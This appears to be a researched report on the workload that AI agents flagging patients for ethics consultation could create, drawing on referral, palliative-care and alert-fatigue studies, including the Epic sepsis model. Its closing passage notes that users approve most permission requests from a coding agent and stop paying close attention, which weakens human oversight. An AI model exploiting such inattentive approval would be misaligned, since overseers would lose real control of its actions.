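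Zheng and colleagues added simple rules that could override a model's choice, and tuned them on the assumption that a missed escalation was five times as bad as a needless one. The share of missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, and needless escalations rose from at most 2% to between 7% and 17%. In one of the new errors, a rule meant to detect numbness in an arm matched "arm" and "numb" inside the words "pharmacy, lot number". The researchers stress that their five-to-one ratio does not measure clinical harm or staff costs.

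Gabriel and Olawuyi compared their three models with some crude strategies. In one scenario they set a high penalty for sending an emergency patient home and a low one for needless referrals. Referring every patient immediately, without reading the case, incurred the lowest penalty and did better than all three models. Half of their cases were emergencies, which favours this strategy, but the result still clearly illustrates what an agent learns to do if needless flags carry almost no penalty.

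### Repeated flags about one patient

An agent could flag the same patient several times. The 77 New York patients had 113 ethical issues in total, so an agent that filed one flag per issue would file an average of about 1.5 per patient.

Several agents may also read the same record. Suppose a hospital uses one agent for notes, another for orders and a third for discharge planning, and each can contact the ethics service. A dispute like Mrs Garritson's, over whether to attempt resuscitation, would affect the work of all three. Unless the agents share a list of open flags, the service could receive three reports of the same dispute and have to read each one to find that they match.

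Repeated checks also add flags. A doctor who has decided that a disagreement is minor will usually remember this the next morning, but an agent that starts afresh each day may find the same note and flag it again. It may even reach a new conclusion from the same information. Kim and colleagues ran their agent five times on each of 100 readings, and the five ratings differed for 17 of them. A daily check therefore gives the agent a new chance to raise a false alarm, even when nothing has happened that day.

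### Ethical questions about AI itself

The use of AI may also create disputes that hospitals did not have before. Collins, Bhatia and Fanning published a paper in 2025 on how ethics consultation should adapt to them. They had planned to analyse real consultations involving AI, according to Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, but their search found no documented cases. They wrote three hypothetical ones instead:

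- An AI tool recommends an unusual chemotherapy regimen for a patient with advanced cancer and cannot explain why. The oncologist has to decide whether to offer it.
- A tool rates a patient as a high suicide risk and recommends a psychiatric hold. The patient's doctor disagrees but worries about liability.
- Two physicians disagree about a diagnosis, and the AI system supports one of them. It is unclear whether its output should break the tie.

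Collins told Kusterbeck that his own institutions use a fair amount of AI and had not had such a case, although the questions might be arising without reaching a consultation. This source of work is therefore small for now, but it could grow quickly if agents made the referrals. Physicians already wonder whether they must tell patients when AI contributed to a decision, a question that applies to every such decision. A physician would ask an ethicist once and follow the answer from then on, while an agent with a loosely worded instruction could raise the question for every patient.

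### False alarms at the example hospital

When the base rate (the share of all cases that need an ethicist) is low, most of an agent's flags can be false alarms even if it rarely flags a case wrongly. This is because its small error rate applies to the very large number of patients who do not need an ethicist.

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be correct:

positive predictive value = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

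Here b is the base rate, d is the share of true cases the agent detects, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of all other cases it flags.

If 2% of the example hospital's admissions need an ethicist, that is 500 cases a year, about three times the number of consultations the hospital does. The 2% is only a guess, though it is close to the 1.9% of New York patients who had a formal consultation. If the hospital's agents check each admission once, detect 90% of these cases and flag 5% of the rest, they will raise 450 correct flags and 1,225 false alarms a year, so about 27% of the flags will be correct.

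If the agents instead check every patient every day, and the average stay is five days, they make 125,000 checks a year. If each true case needs an ethicist on only one day of the stay, the base rate falls from 2% of patients to 0.4% of checks.

| | One check per admission | One check per day |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per year | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 450 |
| False alarms | 1,225 | 6,225 |
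| All flags | 1,675 | 6,675 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 7% |
| Hours to screen them at 15 minutes each | about 420 | about 1,670 |

The daily checks raise four times as many flags without finding any more patients who need help. Screening the flags would take about 32 of the 46 hours a week that the hospital's ethics staff have for consultation. The remaining 14 hours would cover about 1.2 consultations a week, while people would still request 3.1.

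For half of the daily flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.36%, or one false alarm in every 277 patient-days without a true case. In the medical tests above, the agent Kim and colleagues built had a rate of 14%, and the rules Zheng and colleagues tuned had rates of 7% to 17%. Some of the untuned models had very low rates, but they missed at least a third of the cases that mattered.

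Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be optimistic, because a flag that correctly identifies a conflict still counts as a false alarm here if the people on the ward can resolve the conflict without an ethicist. If value conflicts occurred at the New York rate, and agents flagged all of them and nothing else, they would flag 7,125 admissions, of which at most 500 would need an ethicist. The agents would have a false-alarm rate of 27% and a positive predictive value of 7%, even though they recognized value conflicts perfectly.

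The result also depends on the assumption that each case needs an ethicist for only one day. If each case needed one for three days and the agents flagged it again each day, there would be about 1,350 correct flags, and the share of flags that were correct (the positive predictive value) would rise to 18%. But those flags would still concern at most 500 patients. A hospital that judged its agents by this share would see an improvement that came mostly from repeated flags for the same patients.

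### The load from correct flags

Better accuracy would remove the false alarms and leave the 450 correct flags. The example hospital can do about 208 consultations a year, so the correct flags alone are more than twice its capacity.

Some of them would concern patients for whom someone has already requested help. If all 160 of the hospital's current consultations are among the 500 true cases, 340 cases now get no consultation. Agents that detect 90% of those would add 306 cases, for a total of 466 a year. The ethics service would fall behind by about 258 cases a year even if the agents raised no false alarms and screening took no time.

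This excess is harder to dismiss than the false alarms, because on these assumptions each of the 306 patients needs an ethicist and doesn't have one today. A more sensitive agent would find more such patients. The hospital would have to hire ethicists, find someone else to help with some cases, or decide which patients will not get a consultation.

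## What happened when ethics requests became easier or automatic

The estimates so far depend on assumed flagging rates. Real numbers are available from hospitals that made ethics consultations easier to request or started them automatically under set rules. None of these changes involved an AI agent, but they are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what specialists face when a referral takes almost no effort.

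### An electronic order for clinicians

At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, a request for an ethics consultation used to start with a phone call. A coordinator filled in a form with the patient's background, the ethical issue and the staff involved, and the consultant on call rang back with more questions. According to *Electronic Orders, Education Boost Requests for Ethics Consults*, the hospital later added an electronic order like the ones its clinicians place for most other specialists. The order has a drop-down list of reasons, such as surrogate decision-making, and a text box for anything else. Clinicians can still request a consultation by phone.

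*Ethics consultation requests after implementation of an electronic health record order* (Marathe, Zhang and colleagues) compared the 17 months before the order was introduced with the 17 months after. Requests rose 53%, from 108 to 165, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce (P = 0.007). Both inpatient and outpatient clinicians made requests more often. Requests were still rare, rising from 0.05% to 0.08% of patients.

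The order may not explain the whole increase. Ethicists ran an education effort across the hospital at the same time, which Marathe suggests could be a separate cause. At Houston Methodist, consultations nearly quadrupled after an education campaign. The study of the order also had no comparison hospital to show what would have happened without it, and a count of requests cannot show how many of the 57 extra ones needed an ethicist.

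A 53% rise would still overload the example hospital. Its consultations would increase from 160 a year to about 244, against a capacity of 208, leaving the service some 36 cases behind after a year even with no AI involved. Memorial Sloan Kettering probably had more spare capacity. Even after the rise, it received just over two requests a week, and MSK Library's *Addressing Ethical Questions at the Height of the Pandemic* reports that its service had ten consultants in 2020, including doctors, nurses and social workers.

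It is less clear whether the order helped anyone other than doctors and nurses. Marathe and colleagues found no significant change in the split between medical and nonmedical requesters, but the trade-press article reports no increase in requests from social workers, care coordinators, patients or families. Both can be true if these groups made so few requests that a fall in their share was not statistically significant.

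### A button for patients

The same hospital put a "Request Ethics Consultation" button on its patient portal so patients and caregivers could contact the ethicists directly. Blackler, Scharf and colleagues (2024) report in *If you build it, they will come...to the wrong door* that the ethicists received 74 requests this way and responded to all of them. Only one was a matter for the ethics service. Most of the others came from people who wanted help with care coordination or hospital resources, or who were frustrated with the hospital or their clinical team. The hospital suspended the button after 19.5 months.

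One genuine case in 74 is a positive predictive value of 1.4%, well below the 7% calculated earlier for agents that check every patient every day. The button did not overload anyone because it brought in less than one request a week. At an agent's volume, the same ratio would overload the service. About 63 rejected cases a week would use up the example hospital's spare time, and with 73 rejections for every genuine case, the service would find less than one genuine case a week.

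The two channels probably differed so much because of who was asking. Clinicians order specialist consultations every day and know that a consultation answers a particular question. Many patients have never heard of an ethics service. Kusterbeck reports that, in the experience of Ian Wolfe, an ethicist at Children's Minnesota, parents who contact his service on their own usually have a complaint about their child's care, which the ethicists pass to a social worker or family liaison. But most parents hear about the service from a nurse, doctor or social worker, and most requests from families are about hard decisions, such as whether to continue burdensome treatment. Staff who mention the service may be filtering requests without meaning to.

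The wording of an invitation matters too. A patient with a grievance could easily think "ethics" means the office that deals with misconduct. In Relias Media's *Patients Can Request Ethics Consults, But Almost None Do*, Parker Crutchfield says that patients and relatives make only five or ten of the about 250 requests a year at Western Michigan University's medical school, and that some of them want help filing a complaint against the hospital. The six-hospital Atlantic Health System gives families a brochure that explains what its ethicists do and which concerns they can help with. Jeanne Kerwin, a consultant there, told Kusterbeck that in years of using the brochure they had never had an inappropriate request from a patient or family. That is one person's recollection, but it suggests that patients can use a direct channel well if they know what it is for.

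Requests from patients can be important. Kerwin described a man whose cardiac team refused to switch off his implanted heart pump because it saw this as assisted suicide. He called the ethicists himself, and they needed more than six months to reach an agreement under which he had the pump turned off. So even if a channel brings in very few genuine cases, one of them may take months of work.

Clinicians also send ethics services requests unrelated to ethics. Crutchfield says his service gets them "all the time", so the electronic order at Memorial Sloan Kettering may have attracted some too.

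An AI agent would resemble both channels in some ways. It could apply a definition of ethics consultation that most patients have never seen, but it would also read the same complaints from patients about parking, delays and rude staff. An agent told only to "refer ethical concerns" would have an instruction about as vague as the button's label. A closed list of reasons for referral, with examples of what belongs elsewhere, would be closer to the clinicians' order. Nobody has tested whether such a list would make an agent's referrals as good as a clinician's.

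### A service that grew from 19 requests to 551

Some ethics services handle far more cases than the example hospital could. At one 500-bed hospital mentioned in a Relias Media article, annual requests rose from 19 in 1990 to 551 in 2013. The figures come from *Growing an ethics consultation service*, Gorka, Craig and Spielman's analysis of more than two decades of the service's data. By 2013 the service was receiving ten to eleven requests a week, more than two and a half times the example hospital's capacity.

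But this growth took 23 years, at an average of about 16% a year. In the last section's example, accurate agents would raise the hospital's caseload from 160 to 466 a year as soon as they were switched on. At the average pace of Gorka's service, that increase would take about seven years, leaving time to get funding for more ethicists and train them.

The electronic order may also have had a slightly smaller effect than it appears. A service growing at 16% a year would gain about 23% in 17 months without any new way to make requests. If Memorial Sloan Kettering's service was already growing that fast, the order and the education effort together explain only part of the 53% increase.

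How the service coped is uncertain. In Relias Media's *Ethics Recommendations Span Years for Some Patients*, Gorka credits a culture in which clinicians expect to find ethics recommendations in the medical record. Her ethicists gave informal advice by phone at night without writing it down until the director of intensive care asked them to chart it the next working day. This helps explain why clinicians kept calling, but some of the growth may have come from recording conversations that had always taken place.

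None of this shows who did the work. Individual hospitals have reported 130 to 204 cases per full-time post, and at those rates 551 cases would need roughly three or four posts. Ryan Nash of Ohio State University told Relias Media that large systems with more than 500 consultations a year may have four or five full-time ethicists, though others have one or two. Gorka's service probably either added staff or spent less time on many of its cases. Although its history is good evidence that an ethics service can become very large, it gives little reason to think one could absorb a sudden surge with its existing staff.

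### Ethics consultation by rule in intensive care

Two American trials tested what happens when ethicists go to intensive care patients without waiting for a request. They chose their patients very differently.

In seven hospitals, Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) enrolled patients whose treatment was already in dispute. According to *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a review that includes both trials, the researchers offered ethics consultation to 276 patients and compared them with 270 others. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent less time in intensive care and on ventilators. Death rates were similar in the two groups, so consultation seems to have shortened treatment for dying patients without causing more deaths.

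Andereck and colleagues (2014) enrolled patients who had spent at least five days in one hospital's intensive care unit, whether or not there was a conflict. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) reports 174 patients with the intervention and 210 without, over 28 months. According to *Communication tools for end-of-life decision-making in the intensive care unit*, the ethicist assessed whether each patient could make decisions and what they wanted, helped the family with choices such as whether to attempt resuscitation, and followed the case until discharge. The intervention did not significantly shorten stays or reduce treatment.

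The obvious explanation is that a long stay is a poor sign of a value conflict, since many patients spend five days in intensive care because they are very ill, while everyone agrees about what to do. But the trials also differed in other ways. Andereck's was a small exploratory study at one hospital, and by the time it began in 2007, ordinary intensive care may already have included more of the conversations that an ethicist would start.

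Neither trial establishes whether patients were better off. Bell and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of ethics consultation and found that few used validated measures. They also note that people in the field distrust cost and "non-beneficial treatment" as outcome measures because these can miss what the patient valued. A family benefits from understanding a decision better, even if the length of stay doesn't change.

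Rules like Andereck's also create a lot of work. If an ethicist had seen both groups, the rule would have produced 384 consultations in 28 months from a single unit, or about 3.2 a week. The example hospital's whole service now does 3.1 a week. An agent that relied on a crude marker such as length of stay could therefore double the caseload with little benefit. An agent that found real conflicts would be closer to Schneiderman's method of selecting cases, which had some evidence of benefit.

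### Palliative care by prediction and default

Palliative care specialists have much more experience with automatic referral than ethicists do. They relieve symptoms and help seriously ill patients decide what they want from treatment, so their work overlaps with ethicists' work.

Palliative Connect, a pilot at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, applied a model to medical records to predict each patient's risk of death. *Electronic health record mortality prediction model for targeted palliative care* (2019) describes a before-and-after study of adults on general wards with at least a 30% predicted risk of dying within six months. These patients were due a palliative consultation on their second day in hospital unless their clinician declined it. A nurse phoned the clinician about each patient and noted the reason for any refusal, according to Penn Medicine's *Palliative Connect*.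 If the clinician agreed, a specialist saw the patient that day.

Kate Courtright, a critical care physician, led a much larger trial of a simpler method. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (2024) tested having the records system automatically order consultations for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, though clinicians could cancel the orders. The trial covered more than 34,000 patients at 11 hospitals in eight states, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default*. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all hospitals start with usual care and switch to the new method at different times.

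Two later trials show that much depends on what happens after patients are selected. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to find 562 outpatients with advanced cancer and tested default orders, asking clinicians who opted out to give a reason. The Australian trial *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* identified 4,268 older patients who might be near the end of life, but only notified their clinicians by an alert and a daily email, without ordering a consultation.

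| Programme | Effect on palliative consultations | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Palliative Connect | Up 74% | Records of patients' wishes for future care up 38% |
| Default orders in 11 hospitals | 43.9% of patients, against 16.6% with usual care | Average stay 4.9 days, against 5 (not significant) |
| Default orders in cancer clinics | 44% of patients, against 8% with usual care | 6% had cancer drugs near the end of life, against 16% |
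| Notifications in Queensland | None ordered | No fall in intensive care admissions |

The Palliative Connect figures come from *Recognising dying*, which also reports that clinicians accepted only 57% of the triggered consultations. In Courtright's default-order trial, clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders. The patients and hospitals were different, but how clinicians could refuse probably affected the rates too. A clinician on the phone with a nurse has to consider the patient and give an answer, whereas an order already in the system goes ahead unless someone cancels it. A low cancellation rate is therefore weak evidence that patients needed the consultation. If agents filed ethics requests that clinicians could cancel, most of the requests would probably reach the ethics service.

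The default-order trial is also the best evidence on workload. It did not require hospitals to add palliative care staff, yet patients were 2.6 times as likely to get a consultation. The specialists must have had spare time or taken time from other work or patients. Even so, if clinicians cancelled fewer than 10 of every 100 orders and specialists saw 44 of every 100 patients, at least 46 had an active order but no consultation. Some probably went home before they could be seen. HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* suggests staffing as another possible reason. The queueing arithmetic for the example hospital pointed to the same outcome.

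The benefit of the extra consultations is less clear. HealthDay reports that hospital stays were almost 10% shorter among patients who had a consultation because of the default order. But the average stay for all patients hardly changed, and that comparison is more reliable because the patients specialists managed to see may have differed from those they missed. The National Institute on Aging, which helped fund the trial, concluded that default orders might not directly affect length of stay and that future research could test them together with more staff. The fall in drug treatment near death in the cancer trial is more encouraging, though it does not by itself show that patients felt better.

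Hospitals could avoid the extra workload by sending flags only to the ward team, but the flags may then do little for patients. In Queensland, flags sent this way created no work for specialists and did not reduce intensive care admissions. In Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics*, Courtright warns that predictive models "on their own do not improve care" and need a link to clinical action. That action need not always be a specialist's visit. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) describes a trial at six University of Pennsylvania hospitals in which a prompt asks clinicians to choose between providing palliative care themselves and calling a specialist.

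### Ethicists who search the records themselves

The closest human equivalent of an agent that looks for value conflicts is an ethics team in Japan that reads patients' records without waiting for a request. *Two Approaches of 'Proactive Consultation'* (Kogetsu and Koimizu, 2024) describes how the team had received few requests and began a weekly review of the notes of every patient in its hospital's emergency and intensive care departments. The team looks for patients or families who have not had enough information, problems in how people are making decisions, and dilemmas that the medical team can't resolve alone. When it finds one, it contacts the staff and, if necessary, arranges a meeting. It did more than 100 of these reviews in about three years.

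The reviews also led people to ask for more help. Charge nurses had been reporting "difficulties" to the nursing director, and increasingly these became formal requests to the ethics team. Agents could have the same effect. If ward staff find an agent's flag useful and start calling the ethicists themselves, the example hospital's 3.1 human requests a week will rise while the agents are adding cases of their own.

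Kogetsu and Koimizu also describe a second hospital, where ethicists visit most departments every month and ask staff whether anything worries them. At first staff usually answered "nothing in particular", but after two or three years many departments had something to discuss. These conversations revealed conflicts within medical teams that are hard to see in patients' notes, so an AI agent that read only the notes would probably miss them.

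Neither hospital measured whether patients did better. Kogetsu and Koimizu warn that staff may feel scrutinised when outsiders read their notes, and that reading records without the medical team's consent can raise privacy concerns. They also call the review labour-intensive, even though it covers only high-risk departments. An AI agent could read the records for the whole hospital, but the ethicists would still have to hold the meetings.

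## What clinical alert fatigue teaches, and where the comparison fails

Hospital computers have long interrupted doctors and nurses with warnings about drug interactions, allergies, overdue vaccinations and patients who may be deteriorating. Staff click past most of these warnings, and people who receive many of them, most of little use, tend to pay less attention to all of them. This decline, which researchers call alert fatigue, is the obvious precedent for an ethics service that receives thousands of flags from AI agents. The research explains fairly well why people stop responding to warnings, but it is a poorer guide to how an overloaded ethics service would behave.

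### Why people stop responding

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue against each other. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort and miss useful alerts among useless ones. The second is desensitization, in which they respond to an alert when it is new, then less and less as they get used to it. Hospitals should remove useless alerts if overload is the cause, but a new colour or wording might be enough to restore attention if the cause is desensitization.

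The researchers used the records of 112 clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. For each clinician, the team compared the share of alerts accepted with the number of patients and visits, how ill the patients were, how many alerts appeared per visit, and how many were repeats, meaning alerts the clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

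Each additional reminder clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that they would accept a given reminder, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower likelihood. These are relative falls, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. The number of patients and visits made no difference to acceptance.

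The team followed six new reminders month by month to look for desensitization. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder, showed an early peak in acceptance and then a drop, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

Six reminders are not many, so the evidence against desensitization is thin. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload also has weaknesses, because it compares different clinicians rather than tracking the same clinician as alerts increase. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which the overload explanation does not predict. An earlier systematic review also found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

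The finding about repeats is the most useful one for ethics services, because daily checks by an ethics agent would produce the same kind of repeat. For the typical clinician, more than a quarter of reminders were repeats. A clinician who had overridden a reminder once had an 88% chance of overriding it the next time, and for drug warnings the chance was 99.9%.

False alarms can also teach people to distrust an alert. In other fields, people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it has been correct, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. In the earlier example of agents that check every patient daily, 7% of flags were correct. If ethicists took up only 7% of the flags and could not tell which were correct, they would reach only about 30 of the 450 real cases. Ethicists would surely choose better than chance, but they would have to read the flags to do so.

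### How often clinicians override alerts

A 2006 review of drug-safety alerts found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of them, and papers on alert fatigue usually quote this figure. Later data are no more encouraging. At the New York health centres, the typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Overriding an alert is often the right decision. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has taken two interacting drugs safely for years. Ancker and colleagues did not check which overrides were mistakes, so their results show that clinicians accepted fewer alerts, not that they made more errors. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study that addresses attention more directly. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of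 vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the study surveyed nurses at only one point in time and relied partly on their own accounts.

Staff sometimes turn alerts off instead of just ignoring them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that hospital patients wear. Thirty of the studies reported mainly negative effects, and in some hospitals nurses had deliberately disabled the alarms.

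The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a participant described an alert about resuscitation status that appeared when a clinician opened a patient's chart for another reason, when "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority". An ethics agent would raise similar subjects, and ward staff could easily respond the same way if its flags appeared at the wrong moment.

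### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a hospital prediction tool raising too many alerts is Epic Systems' model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

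Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. At the threshold the hospital used, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it detected) was 33%, and its positive predictive value (the share of hospitalizations with an alert that involved sepsis) was 12%.

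Many of the correct alerts would have added nothing, because the patient was already receiving antibiotics. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's argument that the threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic added that the model might have prevented those 183 patients from being missed. Epic was right that the best threshold depends on who receives the alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, lowering the model's sensitivity further. The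 two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the lead researcher objects that Epic's definition relied on billing codes alone.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 hospitalized adults. The analysis found that the model relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as the treatments they had begun, which may have made it look more skilled than it was. An ethics agent could likewise flag value conflicts that staff already know about, since the easiest ones to find are those a nurse has written down. In the New York study of hospital rounds, the medical teams already knew about most of the conflicts.

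In 2022, Epic announced a new version of its sepsis model that no longer uses antibiotics as a sign of sepsis and that hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, and compares the two versions across 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at three hospitals around Boston, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals.

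| Where | Version | Share of sepsis cases detected | Positive predictive value, per patient visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2, locally tuned | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Boston area, 2024 | 2, not locally tuned | 62% | 14.5% |
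| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, locally trained | 82% | 11% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which it outperformed at all four health systems. It also performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis. In 2026 an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that criticism of its sepsis tools rested mostly on studies of first-generation models, which is a fair point. But in most of these tests, at least three-quarters of the patients the new version flagged did not have sepsis. Sepsis occurred in only about 2% to 7% of visits, which is rare enough to produce many false alarms.

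The figures look worse when researchers judge each score separately, which is closer to what ward staff experience. Tuttle and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 14.5% per patient but only 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. In the four health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The share of correct flags at the example hospital fell in the same way when agents checked patients every day. That estimate rested on guesses about ethics cases, but the sepsis model shows that real hospital software can perform as badly or worse.

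Clinicians' attention to alerts has been measured less well than the alerts' accuracy. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the original model raised so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports that at Yale's hospitals, the Epic model produced over 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023 and staff acknowledged 13% of them. AgileMD sells a competing product, so its choice of example is not neutral.

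Other sepsis alerts have done better. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes one called TREWS. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours than when they did not. The study was not randomised, so the patients whose alerts got a quick response may have differed in other ways. But it is some evidence that staff will use an alert that fits into the way they work, and that patients may benefit.

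### Ways to reduce alerts

Hospitals have tried several ways to cut alerts, with mixed results. The simplest is to silence an alert temporarily after it appears. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues simulated this by suppressing further sepsis alerts about a patient for eight hours. The number of alerts fell substantially, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate.

In the Boston data, silencing alerts for eight hours made the scores worse at separating patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who would not. Tuttle and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the result fell from 0.62 to 0.53. This probably happened because many patients who later developed sepsis had an early false alarm, and the silencing that followed hid the alerts closer to the time they fell ill.

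Ethics flags could fail in the same way. Suppose an agent flags a minor disagreement about a discharge date on Monday, and the hospital silences flags about that patient for a week. If the family and the doctors disagree about resuscitation on Wednesday, nobody will receive a flag. A hospital can avoid this by silencing only repeats of the same dispute, provided the agent can tell one dispute from another.

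A language model can also filter alerts before anyone receives them. Savage, Wang and Shieh (2023), in *A Large Language Model Screening Tool to Target Patients*, tested this on a reminder to prescribe drugs that prevent blood clots. These drugs are usually wrong for a patient who is bleeding. A simple rule would have raised the reminder for all 300 patients in the test, but 228 (76%) were suitable. The model read the doctors' admission notes and removed patients who seemed to be bleeding. Of the 240 remaining reminders, 216 (90%) were suitable.

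The filter wrongly removed 12 suitable patients. It often misread notes that mentioned bleeding only to rule it out, such as "denies melena" (a sign of bleeding in the gut). The model was small by current standards and was tested on old records, so a newer one would probably make fewer such mistakes. Savage and colleagues recommend such filters only where missing a few patients does little harm, which for them excludes drug interactions. Some missed ethics cases would be harmless and others very serious, so their advice does not settle whether an ethics service should use a filter.

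An older method is to remove useless rules altogether. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, so the share they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. This does not prove that they paid more attention. If pharmacists had always overridden half of the alerts, deleting that half would have doubled the acceptance rate without any change in behaviour. Having fewer alerts would still have saved the pharmacists time, which is what an ethics service most needs.

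Hospitals can also sort alerts by severity so that only the most serious interrupt people. The 2026 review of medication alerts reports that this has proved feasible, but only in single-hospital studies. An ethics service would find severity harder to define than a pharmacy does, because a quiet disagreement about a feeding tube may matter more to a patient than a loud one about visiting hours.

There is stronger evidence for sending alerts to the right person. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a randomised project with 598 sepsis patients in one emergency department. When a sepsis flag in the record also notified a pharmacist, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients in the flag group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The project tested the flag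 and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may not account for all of the improvement. For ethics flags, the right person will often be a social worker, a chaplain or the attending physician.

### Seconds for a drug alert, minutes for an ethics flag

The typical clinician in New York received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year, not far from the 6,675 flags a year that daily checks would send to the example hospital's ethics service. But a clinician can dismiss a drug warning with a click. At five seconds each, 5,000 alerts take about seven hours a year, while the ethics flags would take about 1,670 hours at 15 minutes each.

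Because of this difference, an overloaded ethics service would probably fall behind before its staff began to ignore flags. A doctor who is tired of drug warnings clicks past them, so no queue forms, and the harm comes from missing the occasional warning that mattered. An ethicist has to open the chart to judge a flag about a family's disagreement, and often has to phone the ward to settle the matter. If ethicists take each flag seriously, work piles up and patients wait. If a hospital monitored its ethics service by the share of flags that staff override, as pharmacies monitor drug alerts, it might not notice the wait growing from days to weeks.

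Ethicists may also feel less free to ignore a request than a doctor does to ignore a pop-up. Memorial Sloan Kettering's ethicists responded to every request from the patient portal, although almost none were within their remit. But those requests were few and came from people, and nobody knows how long ethicists would keep responding to every request from software.

The number of people reading the alerts also matters. The 112 clinicians in Ancker's study each handled alerts about their own patients, so if one stopped paying attention, the others' patients were unaffected. In an ethics service, one or two people would read the flags for an entire hospital. If they lost confidence in the flags, every patient whose case depended on one would lose out.

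Ethicists would also find it hard to learn which flags to trust. A patient with sepsis usually becomes visibly ill within hours or days, so staff can find out whether an alert was right, although the answer depends on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, the alert's positive predictive value was 11% under the definition researchers commonly use and 7% under one based on a federal quality measure. Ethicists have no comparable definition of a case that needs them. An ethicist who dismisses a flag may never hear what happened to the family, and so could go on trusting an unreliable agent or distrusting a reliable one for a long time.

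The comparison with drug alerts is much closer if the flags go to doctors and nurses first. Each flag would then be one more reminder for people who already receive thousands, and the findings on repeated alerts, timing and role would apply almost directly.

### Approving what an agent asks for

A newer kind of fatigue, which developers call approval fatigue, affects people who supervise AI agents. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, normally asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

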